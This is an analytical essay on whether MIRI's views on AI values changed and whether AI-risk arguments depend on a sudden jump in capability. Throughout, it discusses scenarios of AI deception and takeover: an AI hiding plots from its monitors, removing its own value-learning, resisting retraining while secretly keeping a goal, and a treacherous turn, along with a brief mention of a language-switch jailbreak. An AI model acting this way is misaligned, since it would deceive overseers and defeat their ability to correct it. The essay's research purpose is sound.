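The charge that MIRI changed its mind about machines and values combines at least four claims, which need separate grades. The cut-off is the end of 2019. The verdicts apply to Yudkowsky, to MIRI's publications and, separately, to Bensinger. His 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" often comes up in this debate. One LessWrong commenter cited it as the work of a MIRI employee, but Bensinger says he posted it before he worked there.

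| Claim | Verdict | Deciding text |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would not understand human values | Contradicted | Soares, January 2015 |
| AI systems would not understand human values until they were superintelligent, or nearly so | Too vague to decide (Yudkowsky, 2010); merely compatible (Bensinger, 2013; Yudkowsky, 2016) | The remark about English; "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care"; Yudkowsky's talk |
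| An explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would is hard to obtain | Stated in advance | *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007; *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* |
| It is hard to make an AI care about human values, even if it understands them | Stated in advance | Soares, January 2015 |

### Whether a superintelligence would understand

Soares wrote in January 2015 that building a system "intelligent enough to understand human intentions" is not enough, because its builders must also build it to pursue them. He compared such a system to people, who can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent. He cited chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the point that builders must deliberately give a system the goals they intend.

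Bensinger had been just as clear in 2013. In his essay, somebody asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values, gets a disaster, and wonders whether the AI was too stupid to understand. The answer is "Then it is no superintelligence at all!" Bensinger's preferred explanation is the essay's title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is less direct. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so he gives it a photograph of her and asks it to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air.

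In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky says that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. The example, he says, "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He is right that a mindless pump cannot show what an intelligent machine would fail to understand. But the essay has more to do with AI than he suggests. It opens by sorting genies into types, including one too weak or unintelligent to be dangerous, and later considers what might happen "at higher levels of genie intelligence". It also compares fixing the wish with programming an arithmetic system one sum at a time.

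Barnett replied later in 2024 that he could not tell whether the note was addressed to him, but that he had never held the view it rejects. The passages Barnett quoted in 2023 have the same wording today, so Yudkowsky did not rewrite them when he added the note. Confirming that they date from 2007 would still require an older copy.

### Whether earlier systems would understand

The best evidence that Yudkowsky expected machines to understand people only very late is the 2010 remark he praised, that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". It reads differently in its original thread, where a sceptic had said that a machine might someday understand a sentence, but that a superintelligence controlling the planet "strains credibility". The person who replied compared the gap to the one between Einstein and George W. Bush. They added that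 computers had gone from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters in only a few decades, and doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long.

As a forecast, the remark allows up to a few decades between the two, and one participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that events have not yet falsified it. There is also some evidence that people in the original thread used "understanding" in a demanding sense. When somebody objected that an earlier generation could have said the same about chess, another commenter answered that understanding implies a much deeper model than playing. The remark doesn't mention human values, so it cannot support a firm verdict.

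Bensinger's 2013 essay comes closer. It discusses a "seed AI", the first version of a program that goes on to improve itself. He warned that programmers could not just tell the seed to understand them, because "it may not yet be sophisticated enough" to understand that instruction. They also could not wait and ask the finished superintelligence for help, because asking would be safe only if they had already made the AI safe.

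This argument depends on the order in which AI gains abilities. In a 2024 reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter described an old paradox: an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but an AI that can understand them might already be able to kill everyone. The commenter thought language models had changed this, because AI had gained the understanding before the lethal ability, and developers could now try to train systems to act on that understanding.

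That seems to be the strongest argument that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. But Bensinger wrote that the seed "may not yet" understand, which allows that it might later. He also thought programmers would need to know "in mathematical detail" what a benevolent program looked like, and a chatbot that gives sensible answers to moral questions doesn't give them that knowledge. To derive the claim from his essay, one has to also assume that ordinary conversational understanding would have been enough.

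Yudkowsky's 2016 talk points slightly the other way. In a story he told, programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. As it becomes more intelligent, it suggests giving people heroin, and the programmers penalise it for administering drugs. It then considers altering people's brains to produce natural opiates. By now it can model the programmers well enough to predict that they would object and change its goals, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. The programmers are excited because it seems to be getting many new moral problems right.

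So by 2016 Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that gave good moral answers while its makers could still change it. He doesn't say in the story whether that stage would last for days or decades, and the machine may already be close to superintelligence. The story is therefore consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it.

No text considered here states that earlier systems would not understand human values. But Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early. That admission should count heavily as evidence of what they expected, but it cannot change the grades of the old texts.

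Barnett suspected that this expectation explained why specifying objectives had looked so difficult. Bensinger replied that failing to predict good language models is different from thinking that poor language ability was a major part of the alignment problem. He asked how, concretely, better language ability would help people control a superintelligence. One critic suggested making systems reason in text that people could read. Bensinger agreed that MIRI had been interested in such research, but did not think it came close to solving the problem.

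Yudkowsky said that language models "possibly ending up at the center" of advanced AI was a small reason for optimism, because people might be able to keep human language at the centre of a machine's thinking. He thought the success of deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism, because its workings are opaque.

### Whether an explicit function would be hard to obtain

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* settles this for Yudkowsky. He imagines that the user forbids explosions after the first one, and the mother then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new exception leaves other ways for the wish to go wrong. Yudkowsky says the wish is turning into a giant table of the user's judgments about every possible future, and that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality". He mentions a project to write out safe wishes in full and fears that it is futile.

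In his 2024 reply, Yudkowsky gave a narrower account of the essay. He said it was about how much information has to go into a system's preferences, and that the exact amount hardly mattered if it was between a hundred and a billion bits. If it were 13,333 bits, he said, nothing in the essay ruled out that putting them in might be as easy as having people type 13,333 yes-or-no answers. That is a fair description of the essay's central point about complexity. But calling the attempt to write out safe wishes futile is also a claim about how hard specification is, at least when people do it clause by clause.

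An Arbital page that Barnett quoted in 2024 says that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right goal were very simple to encode. It says the complexity of human values makes the task difficult, because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

MIRI's technical agenda supports the same verdict on the institute. It says that writing out the operators' full intentions is implausible, and that sentence predates 2017, because the reference to a 2017 paper in the version Barnett quoted is missing from the earlier version. The agenda also says that a system can learn to recognise cats from examples, even though nobody could write a rule for doing so, and that an AI might learn values in a similar way. Language models did learn from examples, so this passage could make it look as though MIRI was right about the method but said nothing about how difficult it would be.

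A later passage in the same section of the agenda rules that out. A training set that covered every relevant dimension of value would be difficult to create "for the same reason that specifying human value directly is difficult". If people labelled scenes of happy humans as good and scenes of suffering humans as bad, a system might learn to value anything human-shaped that looked happy, and build simple animatronic figures. Almost anybody would call that a bad outcome, so the agenda predicted that even ordinary human judgment would be difficult to match.

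Barnett therefore has good support for his historical claim and some support for his conclusion about GPT-4. A modern chatbot can easily explain why a world full of cheerful animatronics would be worthless, and nobody had to write a rule about animatronics first. In that respect, the problem looks easier than MIRI suggested.

But MIRI had also asked for a function that would rate outcomes correctly even under a powerful search, and GPT-4 does not provide one. Soares warned in January 2015 about "unforeseen maximums". A superintelligence searching for the highest-scoring outcome might find one that nobody had imagined and that the function wrongly rated as excellent. He gave the example of an algorithm that researchers used to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. A function can give sensible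 answers to nearly every question people ask and still have errors that such a search would find.

MIRI published this requirement eight years before GPT-4, so it did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. The requirement also shows why Barnett's standard of an average person's judgment may be too low. If a machine optimises for a function's output, the function's rare mistakes can matter more than its usual accuracy.

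Bensinger asked what problem people would solve by consulting an AI about values when they could already consult a human. A defender of MIRI similarly said that a very short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, but nobody thinks such a program solves part of the alignment problem. Critics answered that a person on the phone would be slow and lack the context for the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system. That would be a practical advantage, but it does not deal with unforeseen maximums.

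After Barnett clarified that he meant an explicit function that people could use, Bensinger wrote that he did not think MIRI had ever considered this an important part of alignment. If he meant the objective function for an advanced AI, that is hard to reconcile with MIRI's publications. Taylor and colleagues (2016), writing for MIRI with Yudkowsky as a co-author, named "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major technical obstacles, alongside designing systems that avoid harm even when the objective is imperfect. An Arbital page from the same period describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to the page, having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", and as of 2017 no formal proposal for learning one had survived criticism.

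Bensinger may have meant only a tool that answers moral questions about as well as an ordinary person. Those two texts do not discuss such a tool, so they neither confirm nor refute his recollection of what MIRI thought about it.

### Whether it would be hard to make an AI care

Soares's 2015 paper states this claim as directly as the previous one. It says a superintelligence would need to learn in detail what people value "and be motivated by this knowledge". Soares describes a system that has wrongly learned to value animatronics and is still receiving training data. The system predicts that more data would make it value animatronics less and build fewer of them, so if it can modify itself, it may remove the part that learns values. Such a system could fully understand what its makers were trying to teach it.

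Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2015 answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* He described an AI that learns from examples of happy, smiling people and at first makes people smile. Its makers take this as evidence that their method works, but the method fails once the AI becomes more intelligent. The distinction between understanding and caring therefore predates GPT-4, so people did not invent it to explain GPT-4 away.

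But the distinction did not mean quite the same thing in every text. Barnett noticed that the AI in Bensinger's 2013 essay cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote, and does not care that they meant something else. People who hear that "the genie knows but doesn't care" may instead imagine an AI that receives the right goal and ignores it, which is almost the opposite. Bensinger agreed with Barnett's reading and said that parts of the essay now seemed to him false or confusing, including the suggestion that programmers could give an advanced AI a handwritten function at all.

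In that essay, the AI fails to care about human values because its makers failed to specify them, so the first of Barnett's two difficulties causes the second. Later writers separated the problems more clearly, partly because developers now shape a system's behaviour through training and may not know what goal it has acquired.

Bensinger argued that training should produce an understanding of human values more easily than it produces caring about them. An AI with false beliefs about the world will make mistakes, so reality "bites back", but an AI with bad values may perform just as well as one with good values. A critic replied that developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as false predictions. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that secretly wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that pleasing its makers will help it do so, it will behave well and training will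 not remove the secret goal. This disagreement is about whether alignment is hard, which old texts cannot settle.

The early texts do not support the idea that caring was nearly the whole problem. Soares has written that he has "long said" that most of alignment is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. He may have said so in conversation, but the publications considered here do not emphasize it that much, and Taylor and colleagues treated the choice of objective as a major obstacle. Bensinger acknowledged that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. The evidence suggests that MIRI changed its emphasis, but that both premises had been present for years.

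### Barnett's restatement and some predictions

A year later, Barnett had not changed his mind, but he said he had been careless with his language and should not have adopted MIRI's framing of the problem. He offered a clearer version and noted that it was not identical to the original. He wrote that around 2015, people theorising about AI safety commonly expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly even where this defeated the developers' intentions. He considered this worry misguided when applied to language models, because they usually do what people mean.

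The restatement is easier to understand and to compare with how chatbots behave, but it is harder to test as a historical claim. Barnett had originally accused three named people and quoted their work, whereas the restatement is about a "common belief", particularly on LessWrong, and includes no quotations. The MIRI texts show that some people worried about rigid goals, but finding out how common the belief was would require a sample of posts from the period. The restatement also shifts attention from whether people can obtain a value function to how a system behaves, so evidence for one version does not automatically support the other.

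In his exchanges with Yudkowsky, Barnett suggested, as a charitable interpretation, that Yudkowsky had always expected these problems only in systems far more capable than GPT-4. He asked whether either of two future observations would count against that theory. The first was an AI that matched a very able person on long tasks and pursued goals over several months, but followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down or modify it. The second was a world in which AI had automated much of science and shops sold strawberries that machines had copied cell by cell, yet humanity had not died out.

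In 2023, Soares predicted that the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1991, would not come up with certain ideas about what a superintelligence should do, such as Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly). He called this only a tangential test of whether a model could identify what was worth optimising for. It would also be expensive, because it requires training a large model on old text alone.

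### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Research from 2025 and 2026 can show how well the old distinctions describe current systems, but it cannot change the grades, which depend on what people wrote before 2020.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied cases in which a model responds to the literal content of a message but not to what the sender wanted. All six models tested, from four families, represented the sender's intention internally, even when the message only implied it. Three of them still failed to act on it by default. So a language model can represent an intention without acting on it, which slightly supports Yudkowsky's distinction. But the study tested only one kind of intention, and the failures may partly reflect how readily each model offers feedback. A chatbot that fails to act on a hint is also very different from a superintelligence with alien goals, and the three models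 that did act on the intention fit Barnett's description.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) says that turning people's implicit preferences into an explicit function "remains unsolved", because preferences are vague and depend on context. So some researchers still consider Barnett's first problem open. But the paper's standard is a function that developers could safely maximise, which is stricter than matching an average person's answers.

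*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) is relevant to a more specific proposal in Soares's 2015 paper. Soares wanted a system to notice when its training left some part of human values unclear, and to ask its operators about it. He worried that it might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second on hills, and only much later ask whether happy-looking figures needed brains. The 2026 study examines incomplete instructions that people give because they misunderstand what an AI knows or can do. It reports that language models often answer immediately when they should first ask what the person wants.

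## Worked judgement: did the case need a sudden jump in capability?

Everyone agrees that Yudkowsky predicted a sudden jump in AI capability, but they disagree about whether the AI risk case depends on one. A quotation can show that an author believed a premise, but not that the argument needs it. To find that out, a reader has to write down the argument, remove the premise and check whether the conclusion still follows.

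### Collier's charge and the replies

In her September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier wrote that fast takeoff was "a key plank" of MIRI's earlier story, and that the new book barely defends it, though the book's conclusion still depends on it. She found two sentences about it in the introduction and no argument that it is likely. She thought this dependence was clearest in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Engineers usually learn from their failures, so having a single attempt would make success very unlikely. But Collier argued that we get only one attempt if today's AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it teaches us nothing. She expected more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

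In reply to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said he does not believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier reports this in one sentence without giving Yudkowsky's reasons, so the fuller defence comes from Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025) went through a summary of the book point by point. The points were that superintelligence is possible, that its mind would be alien, that training cannot reliably make it nice, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to seek power. None of these claims depends on how quickly AI improves.

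Harms guessed that Collier's real objection was to the next point, that people get only one chance. He compared this to astronomers discovering late that an asteroid is heading for Earth. Existing knowledge of spaceflight would help people deflect it, but they would still have only one attempt, because failure would kill everyone. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares gave the AI in the book's fictional takeover little ability to improve itself, to show that their argument did not depend on substantial self-improvement.

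Harms was answering a different version of Collier's review from the one now online. He quotes her as calling an "intelligence explosion" load-bearing "for everything that follows". The current version discusses fast takeoff at that point and makes the narrower claim that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe the arguments for certain doom. Anyone who judges his rebuttal against the current wording will think he missed her point.

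In a comment on his post, Clara Collier agreed that her most extreme formulation had been inaccurate, but she still held that the book requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between earlier systems and the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. She thought the case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but could not see how it could be certain. This was an open revision that left much less to argue about, because she no longer said that the danger itself depended on an intelligence explosion.

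The discussion then turned to the book's story, in which engineers leave an AI called Sable thinking for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to change itself during training and begins to think in a way its monitors cannot follow. Collier saw this as a discontinuity. A commenter objected that AIs before Sable had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that engineers had given Sable its non-human way of reasoning. Collier conceded that she should have been more specific about the engineers' part, but pointed to a later passage in which Sable's thoughts turn into something like a new language. Another commenter, sympathetic to the book, agreed that this amounts to a sudden jump in capability that breaks the oversight tools.

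Collier seems to be right that the story contains a sudden jump in capability, but that does not prove that the argument needs one. Harms's point about what Yudkowsky and Soares intended also does not prove that they succeeded in making the argument without one.

### Four meanings of a jump

The question is hard to judge partly because people use "jump" for at least four things. The first is FOOM, which an AI drives by improving itself. The second is a fast takeoff, which could have any cause. The third is a discontinuity, which is a break from the previous trend. The fourth is crossing a threshold, such as becoming able to defeat humanity, which an AI could do after slow, steady progress.

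AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. If test scores usually rise by 10 points a year and a new system scores 50 points above the trend, that is a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument it had seen for a large discontinuity in AI.

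Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* contrasts guns with nuclear weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and many small inventions gradually improved them, with the pace rising sharply during the industrial revolution. A nuclear chain reaction will not happen until several breakthroughs are in place. People who expect a discontinuity in AI generally think intelligence is more like nuclear weapons.

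### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect a jump in his 2008 debate with Hanson. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that improves its own methods of thinking also gets better at improving them. He thought this process should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", because a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He doubted that progress would stay on its old curve once computers were doing the research, though he said he was not literally proposing the equation dy/dt = e^y, whose solution becomes infinite in a finite time.

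His second reason did not depend on self-improvement. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do. He thought this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a critical threshold, beyond which a small change makes a machine much more powerful.

Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He also asked why the same reasoning did not apply to other tools that help people make better tools, such as Douglas Engelbart's plan to use computers to improve the work of designing computer systems. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took over the gradualist side of this debate and revisited some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post. Yudkowsky therefore knew by 2008 that informed people expected gradual progress.

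By 2017 he tied a jump less closely to self-improvement. In a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was "only one input" into how capability grows. He gave the example of programs that had recently become much better at the board game Go without redesigning themselves. He made this revision of emphasis openly, before the 2019 cut-off, in response to evidence that he thought supported rapid gains.

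### How much Bostrom relied on it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not exclude a slow one. His model was a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given amount of progress takes. Bostrom expected effort to increase sharply after "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

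The equation alone does not determine how fast this would be. Suppose that after crossover the effort equals cI, where I is the AI's intelligence and c is a constant, and that recalcitrance stays fixed at R. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling every (R × ln 2)/c units of time. Depending on c and R, the doubling time could be a day or ten years. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear.

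Katja Grace set out the chapter's argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), but said she did not think it worked. She illustrated crossover with Google. If a better search engine let people find things 10 per cent faster, and Google's staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, the company would save only 0.05 per cent of its time, and its next improvements would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. A company, or an AI, must supply most of what it needs for its own work before this kind of feedback matters much.

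Bostrom also suggested that an AI might make rapid gains by reading the whole internet once it reached human level. A commenter on Grace's post asked why it would not already have read most of the internet on its way there. Language models did develop in that order, so reading the internet could no longer produce much of a sudden jump. Bostrom's other suggestion was that AI might leap from below human ability to far above it once programmers found a single missing insight. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "grossly implausible" that one insight would be enough, given how many different abilities make up human intelligence.

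Two careful readers disagreed about whether Bostrom's conclusion needed the jump. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the argument so that three premises support the prediction of a takeover. A superintelligence would be able to seize any resources on Earth, it could have almost any final goal, and almost any goal would lead it to acquire resources. On this map, the feedback loop supports only the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century.

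Adamczewski concluded in a study published on 25 May 2019 that the assumption of a sudden jump was crucial. In his analysis, three further steps depend on it. A single AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, only if it got far ahead of every rival. People would be unable to solve alignment by trial and error only if dangerous AI arrived before they had learned from weaker versions. A "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, would be likely only if people had not already caught weaker systems trying and failing to deceive them.

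The two readings are compatible if they answer different questions. The takeover step in Betz's map starts with an AI that already has the power to take over. Adamczewski asked how an AI could gain that power without rivals or warnings getting in its way. His question is the relevant one here because nearly everyone agrees that an AI with irresistible power and bad goals would be dangerous.

Adamczewski may have overstated the case for the treacherous turn, though. Bostrom's illustration starts with decades of gradual improvement in cars, robots and military drones, during which people conclude that smarter AI is safer. He also describes a version without deception, in which an AI that wants to please its sponsor does so in normal ways until it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. This version requires the AI to reach a threshold of intelligence,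 but it could do so slowly.

### Who dropped the premise

By Adamczewski's account, Christiano and Grace had dropped the sudden jump from their argument. They argued that if people deploy advanced AI throughout the economy before solving alignment, human values will eventually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski noted that they seemed undecided on whether to call this an existential risk. The newer arguments about misuse, war and competition did not depend crucially on a jump either, but he thought the harms they described were rarely existential in scale. All the newer arguments were also less detailed than Bostrom's. Adamczewski therefore asked members of the community to say which argument actually motivated them.

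"Dropped" describes the change in the argument, but it would be misleading to say that Grace or Christiano dropped the premise. Grace rejected Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff in the year his book came out. She also estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. He thought an abrupt change was "not too likely" and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was rapid. Neither had to abandon the premise later, so at least part of the shift Adamczewski described came from a change in who was making the argument rather than from people changing their minds.

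Commenters on the study made two useful objections. One pointed out that the old and new arguments do not divide neatly by whether they rely on a sudden jump. Early worries about whether an AI would keep its values while modifying itself do not depend on one, while the newer worry about arms races assumes that a sudden gain would reward whoever moves first. Another had the impression that many people who cared about a jump thought it less than 50 per cent likely, but prepared for it because it would be so bad. If so, their argument required only that a jump was possible, which gradual progress so far would not refute.

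Garfinkel, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a broader complaint in a July 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He said the classic arguments imagined a "brain in a box", a single system whose abilities leap ahead in a world otherwise much like today's. If progress were smoother, he expected people to see small failures before large ones and to have some institutions ready. He admitted this would not guarantee success, since people saw climate change coming and still handled it badly. He found the more rigorous arguments unconvincing, and the newer ones he preferred often consisted of a couple of recent blog posts.

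*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* defends the older writers by arguing that they overextended a sound argument. A machine that is better than people at everything, including AI research, would probably improve very fast. Christiano said in an interview that people working on alignment roughly agreed about this and disagreed mainly about what would happen beforehand. On this view, Yudkowsky's 2008 argument describes a sufficient condition for rapid growth. His mistake was to assume that growth would stay ordinary until an AI met that condition, even though weaker AI could speed up research by smaller amounts before then.

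This is a fair account of the growth argument, and it shows that the field kept some of its assumptions. It gives less support to the steps Adamczewski identified, because those depend on what people have time to see and fix before AI reaches the explosive stage.

### Yudkowsky and Tallinn in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed these issues in text conversations that MIRI later published. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of Skype, added comments. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that an AI would fall into a kind of pit once it became general enough. Tallinn wrote that recursive feedback could cause the discontinuity, but that "simply cranking up the parameters of an ML [machine learning] experiment would also suffice".

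Yudkowsky answered that these were separate propositions. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could climb to superintelligence. He also thought that, before then, performance might rise a lot just because developers used more computing power or trained for longer. The two agreed to call this earlier stretch a "slide", which might or might not carry an AI over the "edge" into the "fall". Yudkowsky said his model did not strongly constrain how fast the slide would be, but it did imply that an AI that slid far enough would go over the edge.

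In 2021 he still strongly expected a jump, but he allowed that the approach to it might be gradual. He thought a gradual approach might not help, because a young AI might plot openly at first, then realise that its operators were watching and hide its plans. He expected the operators to congratulate themselves on having fixed the problem. In this story people get a warning but misread it, so the disaster no longer depends on there being no warning.

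These remarks date from after GPT-3, so they can't show what Yudkowsky thought before large language models. But they do show that, four years before Collier's review, he had an argument that didn't require a sudden start.

### Taking the jump away

The strongest version of the argument can be written with five premises:

1. People will eventually build an AI able to take control from humanity.
2. Their methods at that time will not reliably give it the goals they intend.
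3. With almost any other goals, the AI would benefit from taking control.
4. The AI will arrive through a jump, far ahead of its rivals and unlike anything people have been able to study.
5. If it takes control, people will not be able to undo this.

Together, the five premises imply that people get one try, that a single AI comes to dominate, and that catastrophe is close to certain. The next step is to remove premise 4.

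"One try" covers two claims. Christiano, in a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between having to succeed on the first "critical" try and being unable to learn anything from experiments before it. The first claim still holds, because premise 5 is enough to support it. In Harms's asteroid example, experience with rockets does not provide a second attempt. The second claim no longer holds, and only that claim would make failure nearly inevitable.

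Defenders have suggested several replacements for premise 4. Harms notes that an AI too weak to take over has little to gain by plotting, so the first dangerous one might also be the first to scheme seriously. One commenter compared this to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose seals held back hot gas until a cold morning when they failed completely. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, pressed Yudkowsky on this point, arguing that Yudkowsky's case requires crucial phenomena that nobody would have observed in weaker models, even by looking harder.

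Other replacements for the sudden jump rely on how people behave. A commenter on Adamczewski's study imagined decades of worsening accidents during which governments argue, some countries ban the research and others speed it up. He was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but less sure about anything quicker. According to a draft newsletter summary in the same discussion, people might notice a misaligned system, find it hard to fix, and keep using it because it was "aligned enough" to be useful.

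Evidence could count for or against each of these arguments. Researchers can check, for example, whether deception appears in weak models and whether fixes for one model still work on the next. The 2025 book offers some evidence of this kind, reporting that companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but that in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier answered that companies have fixed many such problems once they tried. But someone who relies on one of these arguments has replaced premise 4 with another premise, which needs its own defence.

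The prediction that a single AI will dominate is the part of the case that most clearly depends on a sudden jump. If several developers improve their systems gradually and at a similar pace, none gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest. The newsletter summary explains that this might not matter, because a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, whereas humans could lose control because of the gap between AIs and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the second gap when they write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs. They would then need to explain why those AIs would act together against people, or why people would lose even if the AIs did not. Collier raised a smaller version of this problem when she asked why all the copies of Sable stay loyal to one another.

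Whether near-certain catastrophe survives depends on how much a gradual approach would help. Let J be the probability of a jump, *a* the chance of catastrophe if there is one, and *b* the chance if there is not. The overall chance is then:

J × a + (1 − J) × b

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent if there is a jump (*a*) and 40 per cent if there isn't (*b*). These figures are invented. If they are 90 per cent confident of a jump, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 90 per cent. If their confidence falls to 10 per cent, the overall chance is about 46 per cent. They therefore need the jump to claim that "everyone dies", but not to claim that AI is extremely dangerous. For someone who also puts *b* at 95 per cent, the overall chance is 95 per cent however likely a jump is.

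Yudkowsky's reply to Collier therefore amounts to the claim that *b* is nearly as high as *a*. He can hold that view consistently, and most of the remaining dispute is about whether he has justified it. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a recent summary of MIRI's case, one participant asked whether three years of working with AIs near human level would change the conclusion, but doubted that researchers would make the necessary breakthroughs in that time. MacAskill argued, in a passage collected in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, that large numbers of AIs could help to align their successors during such a period.

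### Separate verdicts

The grades in the third column are for a single claim, that AI would be likely to cause catastrophe even without a sudden jump in capability. The cut-off is again the end of 2019.

| Whose argument | What they wrote about a jump | The case without a jump | Was the jump load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Expected one (2008) | Merely compatible | For near-certainty, unless another premise replaces it |
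| Bostrom | Fast or moderate takeoff likely, slow one possible (2014) | Merely compatible | For a single AI in control; disputed for the rest |
| Christiano and Grace | Doubted it (2014) | Stated in advance, though for a less definite catastrophe | No |

Yudkowsky's grade could reasonably be higher. In 2015 and 2016 he described AIs that behaved well only until they became more intelligent, and neither story required this to happen quickly. A defender could argue that these stories imply his present view, but he did not address the disputed point, which is whether people could learn from the stages in between. In the evidence here, his claim that the argument works without a fast takeoff first appears after the cut-off. Calling it ad hoc would still be unfair, because his earlier stories gave some reason to expect it.

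MIRI still expects rapid progress. *The Problem* states that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result" in superintelligence. The change is in how much of the argument rests on this expectation. The verdict on Yudkowsky does not apply to Soares.

None of the evidence here shows Bostrom later giving up the premise, so there is no revision to judge in his case. Betz's map implies that he never needed the premise for the takeover step, while Adamczewski's reading implies that he needed it three times. Adamczewski's reading seems better for the book's claim that catastrophe is the likely default, but Betz's may be enough for the weaker claim that superintelligence could be catastrophic.

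Adamczewski's study predates the cut-off and shows that the wider field already had a case for AI risk that didn't need a sudden jump in capability. A critic therefore cannot fairly say that the field invented this case after language models improved gradually. However, someone defending the claim that extinction is nearly certain cannot simply adopt it, because Christiano and Grace were arguing for a different and less certain outcome.

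### What has happened since

Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein. Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there. AI has improved quickly since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but it did so over a long series of models, and several companies have stayed close to one another in ability. By late 2026, the best systems surpassed most experts in parts of mathematics and programming but still failed at some things that people find easy.

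This fits Garfinkel's description better than the brain in a box. He suggested in 2020 that AI systems might overtake people at most individual tasks before any single system could do everything a person can. The comparison with a village idiot and Einstein is also hard to apply, because a single model can resemble either one depending on the task.

Progress has not been perfectly smooth. One defender of the book argued that its story resembles normal AI development, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4 in at least three major ways: it could use tools, it had trained on problems with answers that a computer could check, and much of its training material came from other AIs. But developers introduced some of these changes in models released between the two, so comparing only GPT-4 and GPT-5 makes the gap look more abrupt.

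The record should moderately lower confidence in a jump. Suppose someone was 80 per cent confident that a jump was coming, and the progress so far was twice as likely if no jump was coming. Their odds would fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or about 67 per cent. The evidence is only moderate because neither Yudkowsky's nor Christiano's forecast has had its main test. Yudkowsky's most confident prediction, at least as he stated it in 2021, was about AI well above the best human minds. Christiano expected AI that could raise economic growth to about 50 per cent a year to arrive years before AI that could double output in a year, and growth is still nowhere near either rate.

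Even MacAskill, who thinks sudden leaps now look unlikely, says AI could go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in "months or years". Bostrom would have called that a moderate takeoff, one of the two kinds he considered likely in 2014.
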